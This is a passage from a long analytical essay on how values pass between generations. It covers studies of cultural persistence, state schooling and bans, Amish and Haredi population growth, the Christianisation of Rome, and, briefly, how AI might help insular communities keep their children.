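|---|---|---|---|
| No campaign | 50.5% | 9.5% | 13.6% |
| Campaign, parents don't react | 72.5% | 47.5% | 50% |
| Campaign, parents react | 62.5% | 37.5% | 40% |

The campaign still works very well, but the parents' reactions reduce its effect by more than a quarter. Both sets of parents in this example are responding only to what their children would pick up at school, not acting out of anger, so some resistance would occur even if the state were polite.

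When the campaign ends, the share of inquirers keeps rising slowly towards half, because all parents care equally whether their children hold their values. Without a campaign, it would also have risen towards half, but would have taken about seven generations to reach 40%. The campaign greatly speeds up the change but doesn't affect the final share. To change that, a state would have to alter how strongly parents feel, and it may do so by accident, in the wrong direction.

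Parents also respond to what they think the state will do. In *A model of cultural transmission, voting and political ideology* (Bisin and Verdier, 2000), people vote on which goods the government provides, so elections and the way families raise children affect each other. Several different expectations about the future can then be self-fulfilling. If religious parents expect the next generation to vote for religious schools, they may have more reason to raise children who will use them, and those children then vote for the schools. In such a society, a government might help a value prevail merely by persuading people that it would.

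### How long values last

Nunn offers an explanation of why people keep inherited values. In his model, each generation chooses between two ways of living, only one of which suits present conditions. Some people make the effort to find out which one. Traditionalists avoid that effort by copying someone from the previous generation, and they choose wrongly if conditions have changed since.

Suppose the right choice is worth 10, the wrong one is worth −10, and finding out which is right reduces the payoff by 4. If there is a 10% chance in each generation that conditions are redrawn, about 83% of people end up as traditionalists. If the chance is 30%, copying is riskier and only 36% do. After a change, the old way of life lasts longer where more people copy. Three generations later, about half the population still follows it if 80% are traditionalists, but almost nobody does if 20% are.

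Paola Giuliano and Nunn tested this using ancient climate records. Groups whose ancestors lived in climates that varied more between generations put less weight on tradition today. Among descendants of immigrants to the United States, those from such groups are more likely to marry outsiders and to give up their ancestral language. Traditions can also last after they become expensive to keep. Nunn cites David Atkin's research on Indians who moved to another state and kept their home state's food tastes, even though their favourite foods were now expensive. The worst affected ate 7% fewer calories than they would have if they had adopted local tastes.

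Other researchers have compared places to look for effects over much longer periods. Sevilla (2021), in *Persistence*, reviewed seven well-known papers of this kind and re-ran much of their analysis. One of the papers reports that Africans whose ancestors lived in areas that slave traders raided heavily are less trusting today. Another links individualism to how long the medieval Western Church was present in a country, and a third links ancestral plough use to fewer women in paid work.

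The best test of whether families pass on a value is to study the children of immigrants. They grow up under the same laws as their neighbours, so if they still differ according to where their parents came from, their parents must have passed something on. That could be genes as well as upbringing, as Sevilla points out. Only the papers on the slave trade and the Church gave good evidence that parents pass the difference on. The plough result was no longer statistically significant once Sevilla corrected for the number of outcomes the researchers had examined.

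Sevilla pooled the papers that used natural experiments and estimated that a difference of one standard deviation in historical exposure causes a difference of about 0.11 standard deviations today. He called this pooling naive, and the estimated effect is small in any case. If two regions differed by that much in trust, and answers in each followed a bell curve, a random person from the more trusting region would be more trusting than a random person from the other about 53% of the time.

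Even that may be too much, because neighbouring places resemble each other for many reasons. In Italy, incomes and many other things fall from north to south, so almost any two facts about Italian towns will seem related. Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, scattered 250 imaginary towns across a map and gave each two unrelated scores, one "historical" and one "modern", with nearby towns getting similar scores. A standard test should find a significant link between unrelated scores about 5% of the time, but it found one in about 38% of their simulations.

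They then took a leading result from each of 30 published studies and corrected for this problem. Two results remained significant at the usual 5% level, and two more at 10%. In *Understanding Persistence*, Kelly (2020) had applied simpler checks to 25 studies and found that the estimated effects typically fell by more than half.

Sevilla and the critics sometimes doubt different papers. Sevilla thought the evidence on the Church was the cleanest and worried about geography in the slave trade study. But in Conley and Kelly's first round of tests, which used simple controls for location, the slave trade result held up better than the Church result. Since careful people disagree about which of the best results is most reliable, it would be unwise to base a plan on any of them.

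In *Persistence: Myth and Mystery*, Voth questions the critiques and concludes that persistence is real. He has an interest in the answer because he co-wrote one of the listed studies, which links German towns' massacres of Jews during the Black Death to antisemitic violence there in the 1920s. Sevilla found that only one of the study's outcomes held up after correction, and that the medieval massacres barely predicted the anti-Jewish riots of the early nineteenth century. A hatred could lie dormant for generations and then return, but chance could produce much the same pattern.

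Conley and Kelly write that "we just cannot tell with the data at hand" whether history has an effect. Comparisons between places also miss anything that every place inherited. Christianity changed how people marry, bury their dead and count the years in both Spain and Sweden, so comparing the two won't detect its influence. Some values have obviously lasted for a thousand years, but the evidence doesn't support the hope that a value can easily survive that long in one region while the neighbours believe something else.

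### Which values last better

Immigrant families are a natural group to study because they are small groups surrounded by people with other values. Giavazzi, Petkov and Schiantarelli (2019), in *Culture*, followed several generations of immigrants to the United States and found that they converged on American norms much faster for some attitudes than for others. In an earlier version of the study, on European immigrants, deep personal religious values, political orientation and some family and moral values changed very slowly. Attendance at religious services and attitudes to cooperation, redistribution, hard work, premarital sex and children's independence changed much faster.

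Most earlier research had stopped at immigrants' children. When Giavazzi and colleagues looked at later generations, they found less persistence than people had thought. Judging a new community by its founders' children can therefore be misleading, because they may have picked up a good deal from their parents that they won't manage to pass on.

Twin studies also suggest that parents have more influence over which religion their children identify with than over how much they practice it. In *Selfish Reasons to Have More Kids*, Bryan Caplan describes a study of over 7,000 adult Australian twins. Identical twins were no more likely than fraternal twins to share a religion, even though they share more of their genes, which points to upbringing rather than genes as the source of religious affiliation. Other research he cites found that upbringing had little effect on how religious people became.

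This is mostly bad news for the teacher, because open inquiry is a practice and few people use it as a label for themselves. The closest item on the list of immigrants' attitudes is children's independence, which changed quickly. Those families were moving towards the American norm, though, so a quick change isn't always a loss for someone with the teacher's values. An immigrant's granddaughter may be freer than her grandmother because the old attitude didn't last. Still, the quick change suggests that a small community of inquirers in a society that discouraged questions would struggle to keep the habit, even if its grandchildren still used the community's name.

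### Textbooks and regimes

China has provided the clearest test of whether a state can deliberately shape values through schools. Between 2004 and 2010, its government introduced new textbooks explicitly to shape young people's political views. Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and ideology*, used government documents to identify what officials wanted students to believe, then checked whether students came to believe it.

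The provinces switched to the new books in different years, which made a fair comparison possible. Suppose trust in officials rises by eight points from one school year to the next in a province that has just switched, and by three points in one that hasn't yet. The three points must have some other cause, such as the news, so we can attribute the remaining five to the textbooks. These numbers are invented, but Cantoni and colleagues used the same logic in a survey of about 2,000 students at Peking University.

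The reform often worked. Students who had used the new books trusted government officials more, were more sceptical of free markets and had different views about democracy and political participation in China. The evidence on whether they behaved differently was mixed. Students taught from the old books had the same reasons to give safe answers, so fear alone can't explain the gap unless students also learned from the new books which answers were safe.

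The result is impressive because the Chinese state had also produced the old books, and changing some of the content was enough to shift the opinions of some of the country's ablest students. But these students were still young, lived under the government that had written the books, and heard no rival account in class. We can't know from the survey what they will teach their own children.

*Good-Bye Lenin (or Not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2007) compared East and West Germans after reunification. The two halves of the country had been one society until the war, so the later border worked rather like an experiment. East Germans were more likely to want the state to provide for people, and the difference was greater among older people, who had lived under communism for longer. Communism had changed what people wanted, but the change was fading after the regime ended, as East Germans'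 views moved towards those of West Germans. Schooling can't explain the whole change under communism, because people had also spent their working lives in a system where the state provided almost everything.

Nazi schooling had a longer-lasting effect on individuals. *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) used surveys from decades after the war and found that people who grew up under the Nazis were considerably more antisemitic than Germans born earlier or later. The effect was strongest in districts where antisemitic parties had done well before the First World War. Indoctrination therefore seems to have worked best on children whose families and neighbours told them similar things.

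Those children grew up and had children, and the younger Germans were much less antisemitic. Some of the parents must have kept their opinions to themselves, and others must have failed to pass them on because a new constitution, new schools and public disgrace worked against them. In the model's terms, one regime reached a generation through school, and the next regime reached the following generation the same way. A value that depends on the state can therefore stay with the people who learned it for life and still disappear from the country.

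### Bans that backfired

Governments have also tried to remove values or customs by forbidding them. After the First World War, several American states barred the German language from their schools, partly to make the children of German immigrants more American. Fouka (2020), in *Backlash*, compared German-Americans who had attended school under these bans with others who hadn't. Those who had were less likely to volunteer for the American forces in the Second World War, and more likely to marry other German-Americans and give their children distinctly German names.

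These measures are much better evidence than a survey, where anyone can say they feel American. They record choices that the whole family will live with, such as naming a son Siegfried.

The model offers one possible explanation. A ban removes some of what children would otherwise learn outside the home, which leaves more for parents to do. It may also make parents care more about the outcome, because it shows them that the state does not welcome their culture. Suppose V is 0.1 for a minority and 0.4 for the majority, so that the minority settles at 20% of the population. If a ban makes the minority's parents care twice as much, their V rises to 0.2 and the minority's long-run share rises to a third. A state that wants a minority to blend in should therefore worry about anything that makes the minority's parents more determined to pass on their culture.

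*Political Secularism and Muslim Integration in the West* (Abdelgadir and Fouka, 2020) examines France's ban on headscarves in state schools, which took effect in 2004. It compares Muslim women young enough to have been at school under the ban with older Muslim women and with women from other backgrounds. The ban reduced how far Muslim girls got in secondary school and affected their later work and family lives. It also seems to have made them more aware of discrimination. Their attachment to their religion grew stronger, but so did their attachment to France.

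Supporters often defended this law as a way to free girls from pressure at home, a goal the teacher shares. If the law led some girls to leave school with less education, it damaged one of the things most likely to give them a choice. The teacher might reply that a girl whose father would otherwise have made her cover her hair gained something that exam results don't measure. That could be true of some girls even though the average girl lost out.

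This doesn't show that bans always fail. Researchers are more likely to study a policy that backfired than one that worked quietly, and few descendants of those German-American families speak German today. The backlash affected how people married and named their children for a generation or so, but the families later assimilated anyway. Fouka's study is still good evidence for the fear, set out earlier, that rivals will respond to steering with steering of their own. The rivals here were ordinary parents, who didn't need to organise to respond this way.

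### Help that people could refuse

Some smaller projects have changed behaviour without forbidding anything. In Riyadh, researchers asked 500 married, college-educated men aged 18 to 35 whether women should be allowed to work outside the home, and how many of the other men in their session they thought agreed. The men consistently underestimated how many did. The researchers then told half of them the true figure, and those men were more likely to sign their wives up for a job-matching service. Three to five months later, their wives were also more likely to have applied for a job and interviewed for one.

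Most of the change came from these men learning that others shared the values they already had, so the researchers didn't have to give them new ones. Steering people this way can take very little effort, but it works only where many people privately hold a view and think their neighbours reject it. Telling an Amish congregation what its members really think might only confirm that nearly all of them like being Amish.

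In Italy, another team offered tutoring and careers advice to immigrants' children. Immigrant boys had been choosing vocational schools far more often than Italian boys of the same ability, and the programme closed that gap completely. It had little effect on immigrant girls, who hadn't been behind Italian girls. A programme in Chicago worked with teenagers from neighbourhoods where a boy who backed down from a fight could lose his reputation. The staff taught the boys to stop and think about whether a situation called for standing up for themselves, since a habit that protected them on the street could get them expelled from school. They didn't tell the boys that the habit itself was wrong.

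Nunn argues that these projects succeeded because they dealt with what he calls mismatch, where people follow a tradition that suited an earlier time or another place. The projects helped people notice the mismatch and let them decide whether to change. If there had been no mismatch, people could have carried on as before and lost little. Nunn also admits that many interventions fail and that the failures often go unpublished, so we can't tell from three successes how often this approach works.

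A government that wrongly assumes a mismatch can do serious damage. Bali is a real case of what Hayek feared for his imaginary village. Farmers there used to plant rice according to a religious calendar that coordinated whole regions. In 1979, as part of a development project, the law required them to plant as often and as quickly as they could, and pests overran the crop. The farmers had followed the calendar for religious reasons, but it also starved the pests by leaving all the fields in a region flooded and empty at the same time.

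These cases suggest that the values a state promotes last longer if people still have a use for them after the state stops promoting them. A Saudi wife's salary gives the couple a reason for her to keep working. The Balinese farmers gained nothing from constant planting, which increased the number of insects. It also helps if home and school agree, as they did in the districts where Nazi teaching had the most effect. A state is likely to provoke resistance if it attacks something a family sees as part of its identity. These conditions can help bad values spread as well as good ones, and antisemitism took hold for some of the same reasons that a better cause might.

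### From decades to centuries

None of these studies follows a deliberate attempt to change values for long enough to show whether the change would last as long as the teacher needs. Suppose a survey ten years after a reform found that 80% of its effect remained. We couldn't tell from this how much would survive in the long run. If the effect went on fading at the same rate, about 1% would be left after two centuries. But if the people who changed back had never been convinced, and everyone else keeps the new value and teaches it to their children, most of the effect might survive.

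Data on parents and children can mislead in a similar way, because a low correlation between their survey answers doesn't prove that the outlook behind those answers fades as quickly. Suppose families pass on an outlook with a correlation of 0.8 between parents and children, and a survey question captures only half of the variation in that outlook. The correlation between parents' and children's answers would then be 0.4. Multiplying 0.4 by itself for each further generation would predict a correlation of 0.16 between grandparents and grandchildren, and almost none after ten generations. In this example, the correlation between grandparents' and grandchildren's answers would actually be 0.32. After ten generations it would be about 0.05, which is weak but roughly 500 times what the simple multiplication predicts.

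The studies that do span centuries mostly concern effects that nobody intended. Slave traders weren't trying to make people's descendants distrustful, and farmers didn't adopt the plough to keep later generations of women at home. The slave trade was also far more violent than anything a decent reformer would consider. Even if it left a small effect on trust after several hundred years, we can't infer that a school or a charity could deliberately produce an effect that lasts as long.

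The past may also be a poor guide because the world now changes faster. In Nunn's model, people rely less on tradition when conditions are less stable, and judging by Hanson's figures for economic growth, conditions have become far less stable since 1700. Values might therefore fade more quickly in the next three centuries than in the last three. An insular community could be an exception if it kept its own conditions fairly stable.

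Sevilla found no sign in his seven papers that effects over longer periods were weaker, but the studies are too few and too different to settle the question. He considers it crucial for anyone who wants to change culture for the long term, because whether a project is worth its cost could depend on the answer. If an effect halves every generation, a founder who wants it to matter in 2300 should spend very little on the first generation and a great deal on making sure that somebody repeats the work.

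Religious communities have long passed on their values deliberately. Bisin, Carvalho and Verdier (2021) add religious leaders and institutions to the model of family transmission, because these leaders and institutions promote beliefs on purpose and from the centre. A church has priests to teach parents, schools to teach children and weekly services that bring both back. It also trains new priests before the old ones die, so it doesn't rely on one good generation of schooling.

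## Whether fast-growing religious minorities will inherit the future

Hanson expects descendants of the Amish and the Haredim, or of similar groups, to replace today's dominant culture within a few centuries. In *Four Culture Fixes*, he points out that both groups have doubled every twenty years for over a century. Demographers can check this growth by counting each group's members, how many children they raise, and how many of those children stay.

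### The Amish and the Haredim today

Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) puts the number of Amish in North America at 421,200, up 32% since 2017. The profile gives a doubling time of about 20 years, but the growth since 2017 implies 22. The estimate rose by only 2.5% in the latest year, a pace that would double the population in 28 years, though a single year's change may just reflect how the Amish were counted. Growth may have been faster before 2017. *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth* puts the number of Amish in 1920 at about 5,000. If that is right, the population doubled roughly every 16 years until 2017.

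The growth comes almost entirely from births. Cory Anderson, who studies Amish demography, told Penn State that the typical Amish woman has 6.1 children and that about 85% of people born Amish remain. His figures come from directories that Amish communities print for their own use. Stone, Anderson and Thiehoff (2025), in *Amish fertility in the United States*, checked the directories against a large government survey. The survey doesn't record who is Amish, so they looked for speakers of Pennsylvania Dutch, the German dialect most Amish speak at home, and for German-speaking households without a telephone. Both methods gave a little over six children per woman.

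Hardly anyone joins the Amish. Anderson and Thiehoff found 154 converts in nearly a century, not counting people from closely related churches, and many of the 154 later left. According to Amish America's *Study*, they searched for surnames unusual among the Amish, then asked two converts whom they had missed. So very few people have managed to follow Hanson's advice to join the likely winner, at least among the Amish. But 24 of the converts belonged to a small network of churches in Maine that worships in English, so a more welcoming church might attract more converts.

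Israel's Haredim are harder to count, and two research institutes disagree. Regev and Miletzky (2026), in *State of Haredi Society Annual Report 2025*, identify them with an algorithm that uses school records, home addresses and other government data. Cahaner and Malach (2025), in *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel 2025*, estimate a larger and faster-growing population.

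| | Amish in North America | Haredim in Israel, Regev and Miletzky | Haredim in Israel, Cahaner and Malach |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 421,200 | 1.31 million | 1.45 million |
| Children per woman | 6.1 | 6.2 | 6.5 |
| Share of children who stay | About 85% | About 86.5% | Not given |
| Yearly growth | 3.2% | 3.45% | 4.2% |
| Years to double | 22 | 20 | 17 |

Fertility differs widely among Haredi groups. Regev and Miletzky report seven children per woman among Hasidic Jews, who follow hereditary or charismatic rabbis. The figure is 6.6 in the Lithuanian stream, which puts most weight on study, and 5.3 among Haredim of Middle Eastern and North African descent.

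Retention has also changed over time. The Times of Israel's *'Not an issue of faith, but rather of lifestyle'* reports that about 13% of people raised Haredi and born between 1957 and 1961 no longer identify as Haredi, and that earlier generations left at higher rates. It quotes a researcher who says the community closed itself off more from the 1970s, which made leaving harder. This history fits well with Hanson's assumption that insularity helps a group keep its children.

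### Fourteen doublings

If we ignore early deaths and converts, the size of each generation relative to the last is the number of children per woman, times the share of children who stay in the group, divided by two. For the Amish this is 6.1 × 0.85 ÷ 2, so each generation is about 2.6 times the size of the last. A group whose women have six children grows as long as more than a third of the children stay.

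The world has about 8.3 billion people, nearly 20,000 times the number of Amish. The Amish would have to double between 14 and 15 times to match today's world population. At Hanson's rate of one doubling every 20 years, that would take about 285 years, until around 2310. At their growth rate over the last nine years, it would take until the 2340s.

Fast-growing religious minorities could become a majority sooner if the rest of the population shrank. If other people's fertility fell at once to 1.5 children per woman and stayed there, the two populations would each number roughly 800 million after about 225 years. That fertility rate is too low for the next few decades, because many poorer countries still have higher birth rates, but the calculation shows why Hanson thinks in terms of a few centuries.

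The result depends heavily on what the Amish themselves do. The table shows how many years they would take to match today's world population, assuming 28 years per generation.

| Children per woman | 85% stay | 70% stay | 50% stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 300 | 370 | 680 |
| 5 | 370 | 490 | 1,240 |
| 4 | 520 | 820 | Never |
| 3 | 1,140 | 5,670 | Never |

A drop in fertility of one child per woman would delay fast-growing religious minorities in inheriting the future about as much as another 15% of their children leaving the group. If fertility and retention both kept falling, the forecast would soon lengthen from centuries to millennia.

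The forecast also requires about ten generations in a row to have large families and keep most of their children in the group. If each generation has a 90% chance of doing so, given that the last one did, the chance for all ten is 35%. At 80%, it is 11%. These odds weaken the claim that the Amish will win more than the claim that some such group will. With five groups, each with an independent 11% chance, there is a 43% chance that at least one succeeds. The groups aren't independent, since a new technology or a hostile government could harm them all at once. But someone deciding which group to join still faces the odds for that one group.

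A reader of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, called the forecast a naive extrapolation. In what is evidently his reply, Hanson agreed that it was naive and said he had meant only that it was likelier than any other specific scenario, not that it was very likely. A scenario can meet that standard with a probability of 10%, which is too low to support his advice in *Cultural Rationality* to join the winners early.

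### Whether large families keep producing large families

In *Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth?* (2010), the political scientist Eric Kaufmann made a broader version of the forecast. He argued that strict religious groups have more children than secular people and keep most of them, while moderate religious groups lose members to both strict religion and secularism. Secular societies gain converts, but he expected their low birth rates to eventually outweigh those gains. His argument covers conservative Christians and Muslims as well as the Amish and Haredim, so it doesn't depend on a group of a few hundred thousand people, such as the Amish, growing to fill the world.

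In *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely in the foreseeable future* (2019), Jason Collins and Lionel Page proposed a mechanism that does not depend on religion. People from large families tend to have more children themselves, for both genetic and cultural reasons. United Nations forecasters assume that fertility in rich countries will settle near a long-run average. Collins and Page instead modeled fertility as partly inherited from parents. In their model, people from large families make up a growing share of each generation, so average fertility rises again.

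Samuel Arenberg and colleagues replied to this argument in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* (2022). They pointed out that children can take after their parents in family size, but not often enough for the population to keep growing. Suppose some couples have three children and the rest have 1.5, and 60% of children from the larger families go on to have three. If no children from the smaller families do, each generation of large-family parents is 3 × 0.6 ÷ 2, or 90%, the size of the last. Large families still become more common than they would be without inheritance, but the population eventually shrinks by a tenth per generation.

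The Amish and Haredim pass this test easily, with 2.6 or 2.7 instead of 0.9. Arenberg and colleagues raise a stronger objection to the forecast when they argue that high-fertility groups are having fewer children too, and that nothing guarantees the decline will stop above replacement.

Fertility is already falling among the Haredim. Cahaner and Malach report a drop from 7.5 births per woman in 2003–2005 to 6.5 in 2021–2023. If fertility kept falling by one child every 18 years and retention stayed at 86.5%, Haredi growth through births would end just before 2100. The Taub Center's *Israel 2025* (2025) projects a faster fall, to an average of 4.3 children per woman by the end of the 2030s, based on women now in their twenties. The Haredi population would still grow, but it would take about 31 years to double instead of 20.

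The reasons for the decline seem likely to last. Regev and Miletzky cite the cost of living and more women taking demanding jobs that require longer training. The share of Haredim aged 18 to 24 who are married fell from 46% in 2014 to 36% in 2024. All of this could happen without anyone giving up the ideal of a large family.

Forecasts for Israel also show how fast small differences add up. The country's statistics bureau had projected that Haredim would be 32% of the population in 2065. Regev and Miletzky expect about 23% if fertility stays where it is, and 18% if it averages five children per woman. Tercatin reports in *By 2050, almost one in four Israelis will be ultra-Orthodox, study indicates* that the Israel Democracy Institute expects the share to reach nearly 23% by 2050. If experts differ this much about one well-documented country over a few decades, we should have little confidence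 in anyone's figure for the world in 2310.

The Amish are better evidence for Hanson. Amish women born in the 1950s had about six children, much like Amish women today. Stone and colleagues did find hints that married women in less strict churches now limit their family size, especially in their late thirties, but found no such sign among Pennsylvania Dutch speakers who live on farms without telephones. Religion Watch's *Amish work ethic driving upward mobility?* reports that the very strict Swartzentruber Amish have the most children of all.

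So even if the Amish inherit the future, their descendants may not resemble the average Amish family of today. Suppose one Amish person in twenty belongs to a strict branch whose women average eight children, women in the other branches average five, and all branches keep the same share of their young. After ten generations, the strict branch would make up 85% of the Amish. This would disappoint a teacher who hoped the heirs would be more open to questions than their grandparents, because the least open branch would have grown fastest. However, strict churches might lose more children to milder ones, which would slow or even reverse the shift.

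History gives reasons to doubt that high fertility lasts. Stone and colleagues mention three populations that demographers have long used as examples of very high fertility: French Canadians before 1730, Mormons in the nineteenth century, and the Hutterites, communal Protestants related to the Amish. All three have far smaller families now. French Canadians are the most informative case, because their numbers rose about eightyfold between 1760 and 1960, even though many emigrated. They had their own language, and the Catholic Church ran their schools. In 1950, someone predicting further growth could have cited two centuries of it, twice as long as the record Hanson cites for the Amish, but by the early 1970s Quebec's birth rate was below replacement.

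Hanson could answer that the Amish and Haredim have already lived through the changes that ended growth elsewhere. That is evidence that their growth will last, but weaker than it looks, because we picked them out after other groups had stopped growing. Among many groups with large families in 1900, a few would probably still have them today even if none had a special ability to maintain them.

High fertility may spread without the religious groups that now have it. One commenter on Overcoming Bias compared it to the gene that lets adults digest milk. Someone in prehistory who knew that the gene would spread still couldn't have predicted which people would dominate, because groups mixed and the gene moved between them. A wish for large families could likewise be combined with science, democracy or equal schooling for girls.

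Israel offers another test of this. Non-Haredi Jewish women there have 2.3 children on average, well above the level in most rich countries, and many are highly educated. But the Taub Center expects the average for secular women to fall to about 1.7. It expects religious women outside the Haredi world to average 2.3, so they would need to keep 87% of their children in the community to maintain its size. Pew Research Center found that 9% of Israeli Jews grew up in the "Dati" group, which is religious but less insular, and have left it, while only 3% have joined from elsewhere. The transmission models predicted this difficulty for a devout but open community, which has moderately large families but loses too many of the children.

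### What growth would run into

If all 8.3 billion people in the world were Amish farmers, there would not be enough farmland. The world's cropland, shared equally, comes to about a fifth of a hectare per person, so a family of eight would have around a hectare and a half, or two football pitches. Long before the Amish became that numerous, young couples near the older settlements would be unable to afford land.

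In the 1990s, researchers predicted that this shortage would push the Amish out of farming and bring their birth rates down. Most have found other work, and only 37% of the Pennsylvania Dutch speakers whom Stone and colleagues identified live on farms. But Amish families still have about six children, and Religion Watch reports that the strictest Amish have the largest families whether or not they farm. Families short of land can also move. In the year to June 2026, 43 new settlements appeared and none dissolved.

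Work outside farming may yet affect retention. A carpenter with customers in the suburbs meets more outsiders than a dairy farmer does, and the Haredim already have more of this outside contact. Cahaner and Malach report that 69% of Haredim now use the internet, up from 28% in 2008. Regev and Miletzky report that the share of Haredi primary pupils in state-supervised Haredi schools, which teach more secular subjects, grew from 0.6% in 2014 to 7.8% in 2026. They attribute this growth mostly to money and don't see it as a sign of ideological change. So far the extra contact hasn't led large numbers of Haredim to leave.

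Critics also say that these groups depend on the society they are supposed to replace. One reader of Hanson's blog called them parasitic, and another comment replied that both groups existed long before their neighbours grew rich, but lived less well. That is true, but their growth depends partly on how well they live. Anderson puts Amish life expectancy at 81, which requires modern medicine. If the wider economy collapsed and a third of children died before adulthood, six births would leave four adults, and the Amish would need 520 years instead of 300.

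Israel's Haredim rely on their neighbours more directly. Only 54% of the men have jobs, a third of families are poor, and their households pay about a third as much in income tax, social security and health insurance as other households. Between 2013 and 2023, the number of men in full-time religious study rose by 83%, probably because the state gave them more support. There are now about six other Israelis for every Haredi. If Haredim became a quarter of the population, there would be three, and each would have to pay about twice as much to maintain the same level of support. Haredim would then probably study less, do more paid work and have smaller families, which would slow their growth without ending it.

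Fast-growing religious minorities also need the majority to tolerate them. In Four Culture Fixes, Hanson makes continued tolerance a condition for avoiding human extinction, and his forecast depends on it too. The Amish can end schooling at about fourteen because the United States Supreme Court allowed it in 1972, in *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, partly because they had long supported themselves. A later court, facing forty million Amish instead of a few hundred thousand, might weigh the children's interests differently. Tolerance is already under strain in Israel, where other Israelis have grown angrier since the attack of 7 October 2023 and the war that followed that few Haredi men serve in the army. Only about 2,560 enlisted in 2024.

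As a religious minority grows, it can gain political power as well as attract resentment. Israel's two main Haredi parties raised their combined share of the vote from 8.2% in 1992 to 14.1% in 2022. In a parliament of many parties, that can be enough to decide who governs, so a group can begin to protect its exemptions long before it is a majority.

Becoming a majority would also create problems for these groups. A commenter on Hanson's blog argued that they need a larger society to defend them, and the reply was that they could adapt as they grew. They would have to, because the Amish, for example, refuse military service, and a country with an Amish majority would need either other people to defend it or Amish who were willing to serve. Hanson lists pacifism among the features of our culture that their victory would put at risk. The Amish now practise it far more strictly than we do, but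 they might abandon it in order to govern.

### The Christians who inherited Rome

Hanson compares his forecast to the way Christians took over the Roman Empire. In *The Rise of Christianity* (1996), the sociologist Rodney Stark estimated that there were 1,000 Christians in the year 40, and that their numbers grew by 40% per decade. This gives 6.3 million in 300, about a tenth of the empire's population, and 34 million in 350, more than half. At that rate, the number of Christians doubled in just under 21 years, which is close to Hanson's figure for the Amish.

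Stark's curve shows that steady growth could have taken a tiny sect to a majority without any mass conversion. It can't prove how fast Christianity grew, because he chose both the starting number and the growth rate to fit what historians thought plausible for the fourth century.

Historians disagree about what caused that growth. Stark attributed it mainly to conversion through friends and relatives, but he also thought Christians had more surviving children because they condemned abortion and infanticide and nursed each other through epidemics. Others give more credit to imperial favour and force after the emperor Constantine adopted Christianity in 312.

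Births alone can't explain Stark's figures. At 40% growth per decade, each 28-year generation would be 2.6 times the size of the last. If half of all children died before adulthood, as was common in the ancient world, Christian women would have needed more than ten children each, and every survivor would have had to stay in the faith. Conversion must have accounted for most of the growth. The Amish grow at the same rate today with low child mortality and almost no converts.

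This weakens the comparison in a way that matters to the teacher, because Roman converts had already been to Roman schools. Augustine taught rhetoric before he became a Christian and kept using it afterwards. Bishop Basil of Caesarea advised young Christians to read pagan authors as bees visit flowers, taking what was useful and leaving the rest. When the pagan emperor Julian tried to stop Christians from teaching the classics in 362, educated Christians were furious. The new culture kept parts of the old one because its members had grown up with them. A successor that grew almost entirely through its own births would contain very few people who had grown up with our culture.

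Even so, the Christians chose what to keep. They kept Latin and Greek, the study of grammar and rhetoric, slavery, and most of Roman law, which the emperor Justinian collected and edited in the sixth century. They banned animal sacrifice, and gladiator fights died out in the fifth century. Justinian stopped pagans from teaching philosophy in Athens. A Roman who cared most about law would have been fairly pleased with these heirs, but they discarded nearly everything that mattered to one who loved the old gods.

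Hanson's point that useful knowledge survived the fall of Rome also applies to literature. Scribes kept copying Virgil because schools used his poems to teach Latin. Only 35 of the 142 books of Livy's history survive, and only seven of Sophocles' more than a hundred plays. Much of what we have of Cicero's *On the Republic* comes from parchment that a scribe reused for Augustine's commentary on the Psalms without fully scraping off Cicero's text, which a Vatican librarian found in 1819.

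Aristotle's works were safer because Rome had several successors rather than one. Scholars in Baghdad translated them into Arabic, and Greek scribes in Constantinople kept copying them, while western Europe had only a few. When western scholars wanted the rest, they could get them from both the Arabic and the Greek. If Rome had left only one successor, and its scholars had lost interest, those works might have been lost.

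A value can survive through people who don't share it, but often only as a description in a book until someone adopts it again. Cicero's admirers revived republican ideas, but only after most Europeans had lived under kings for more than a thousand years. This is some comfort to the teacher if she wants somebody in the distant future to have fair elections, but very little if she wants her great-great-granddaughters to have them. The heirs would also need their own reasons to keep the books. The Haredim are very good at preserving and arguing over texts, but those texts are their own, and only 16% of Haredi boys take any of Israel's school-leaving exams.

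### If AI comes first

Hanson's forecast applies only if human-level AI doesn't arrive soon. Forecasters in 2026 are deeply divided about whether it will. In July, the forecasting site Metaculus had a forecast of October 2032 for the first general AI system. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, surveyed in April and May, gave a median of 2050, using a stricter definition and assuming such a system arrives before 2100. At their recent growth rate, the Amish would still number fewer than a million by 2050.

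If human-level AI kept the population from falling, other cultures might not shrink enough for the Amish to overtake them on Hanson's timetable. But insular groups might still endure, because AI could also make it much easier for them to insulate their children.

Today, Christian parents who homeschool have to check books and films, find a suitable curriculum for every subject, and often settle for duller versions of what other children enjoy. An AI system could write thousands of good novels that reflect the family's beliefs, teach excellent mathematics without mentioning evolution, and read every message a child receives. If machines did most jobs, growing up without outside qualifications or contacts would also disadvantage a child less. And if medicine let people live for centuries, the elders who made the rules might never hand over authority to anyone with doubts.

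Liberals often assume that people who could think longer and learn more would adopt something like liberalism. But a devout father might value his faith more than he values believing what a better-informed version of himself would believe. If an AI system's answers contradicted his faith, he could switch to a system whose answers didn't. He might also be right to fear exposing his children to the outside world, since AI could make it much better at manipulating them.

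Better insulation from outside culture would speed up growth less for the Amish than for groups that now lose many of their young. If the Amish kept 97% of their children instead of 85%, they would match today's world population after about 260 years instead of 300. A homeschooling community with four children per couple and 50% retention isn't growing, but if AI helped it keep 90%, it would double every 33 years. The Amish might refuse to use AI anyway. The teacher's community could use it to keep more of its children, but she would have to decide which questions the AI should stop them from asking.

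## Whether long-run competition favours values we would endorse

Large families are only one way for a culture to gain ground, and over many centuries savings, weapons and machines could matter as much. If nobody steers the outcome, the teacher's values will have to compete with rivals who use all of these. In 2013, Paul Christiano argued that the future will probably be much more altruistic than the present. Many people expect the teacher's values to lose because they think a ruthless rival can do without kindness and curiosity, but he argued that this picture is mostly wrong.

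### Selection for patience

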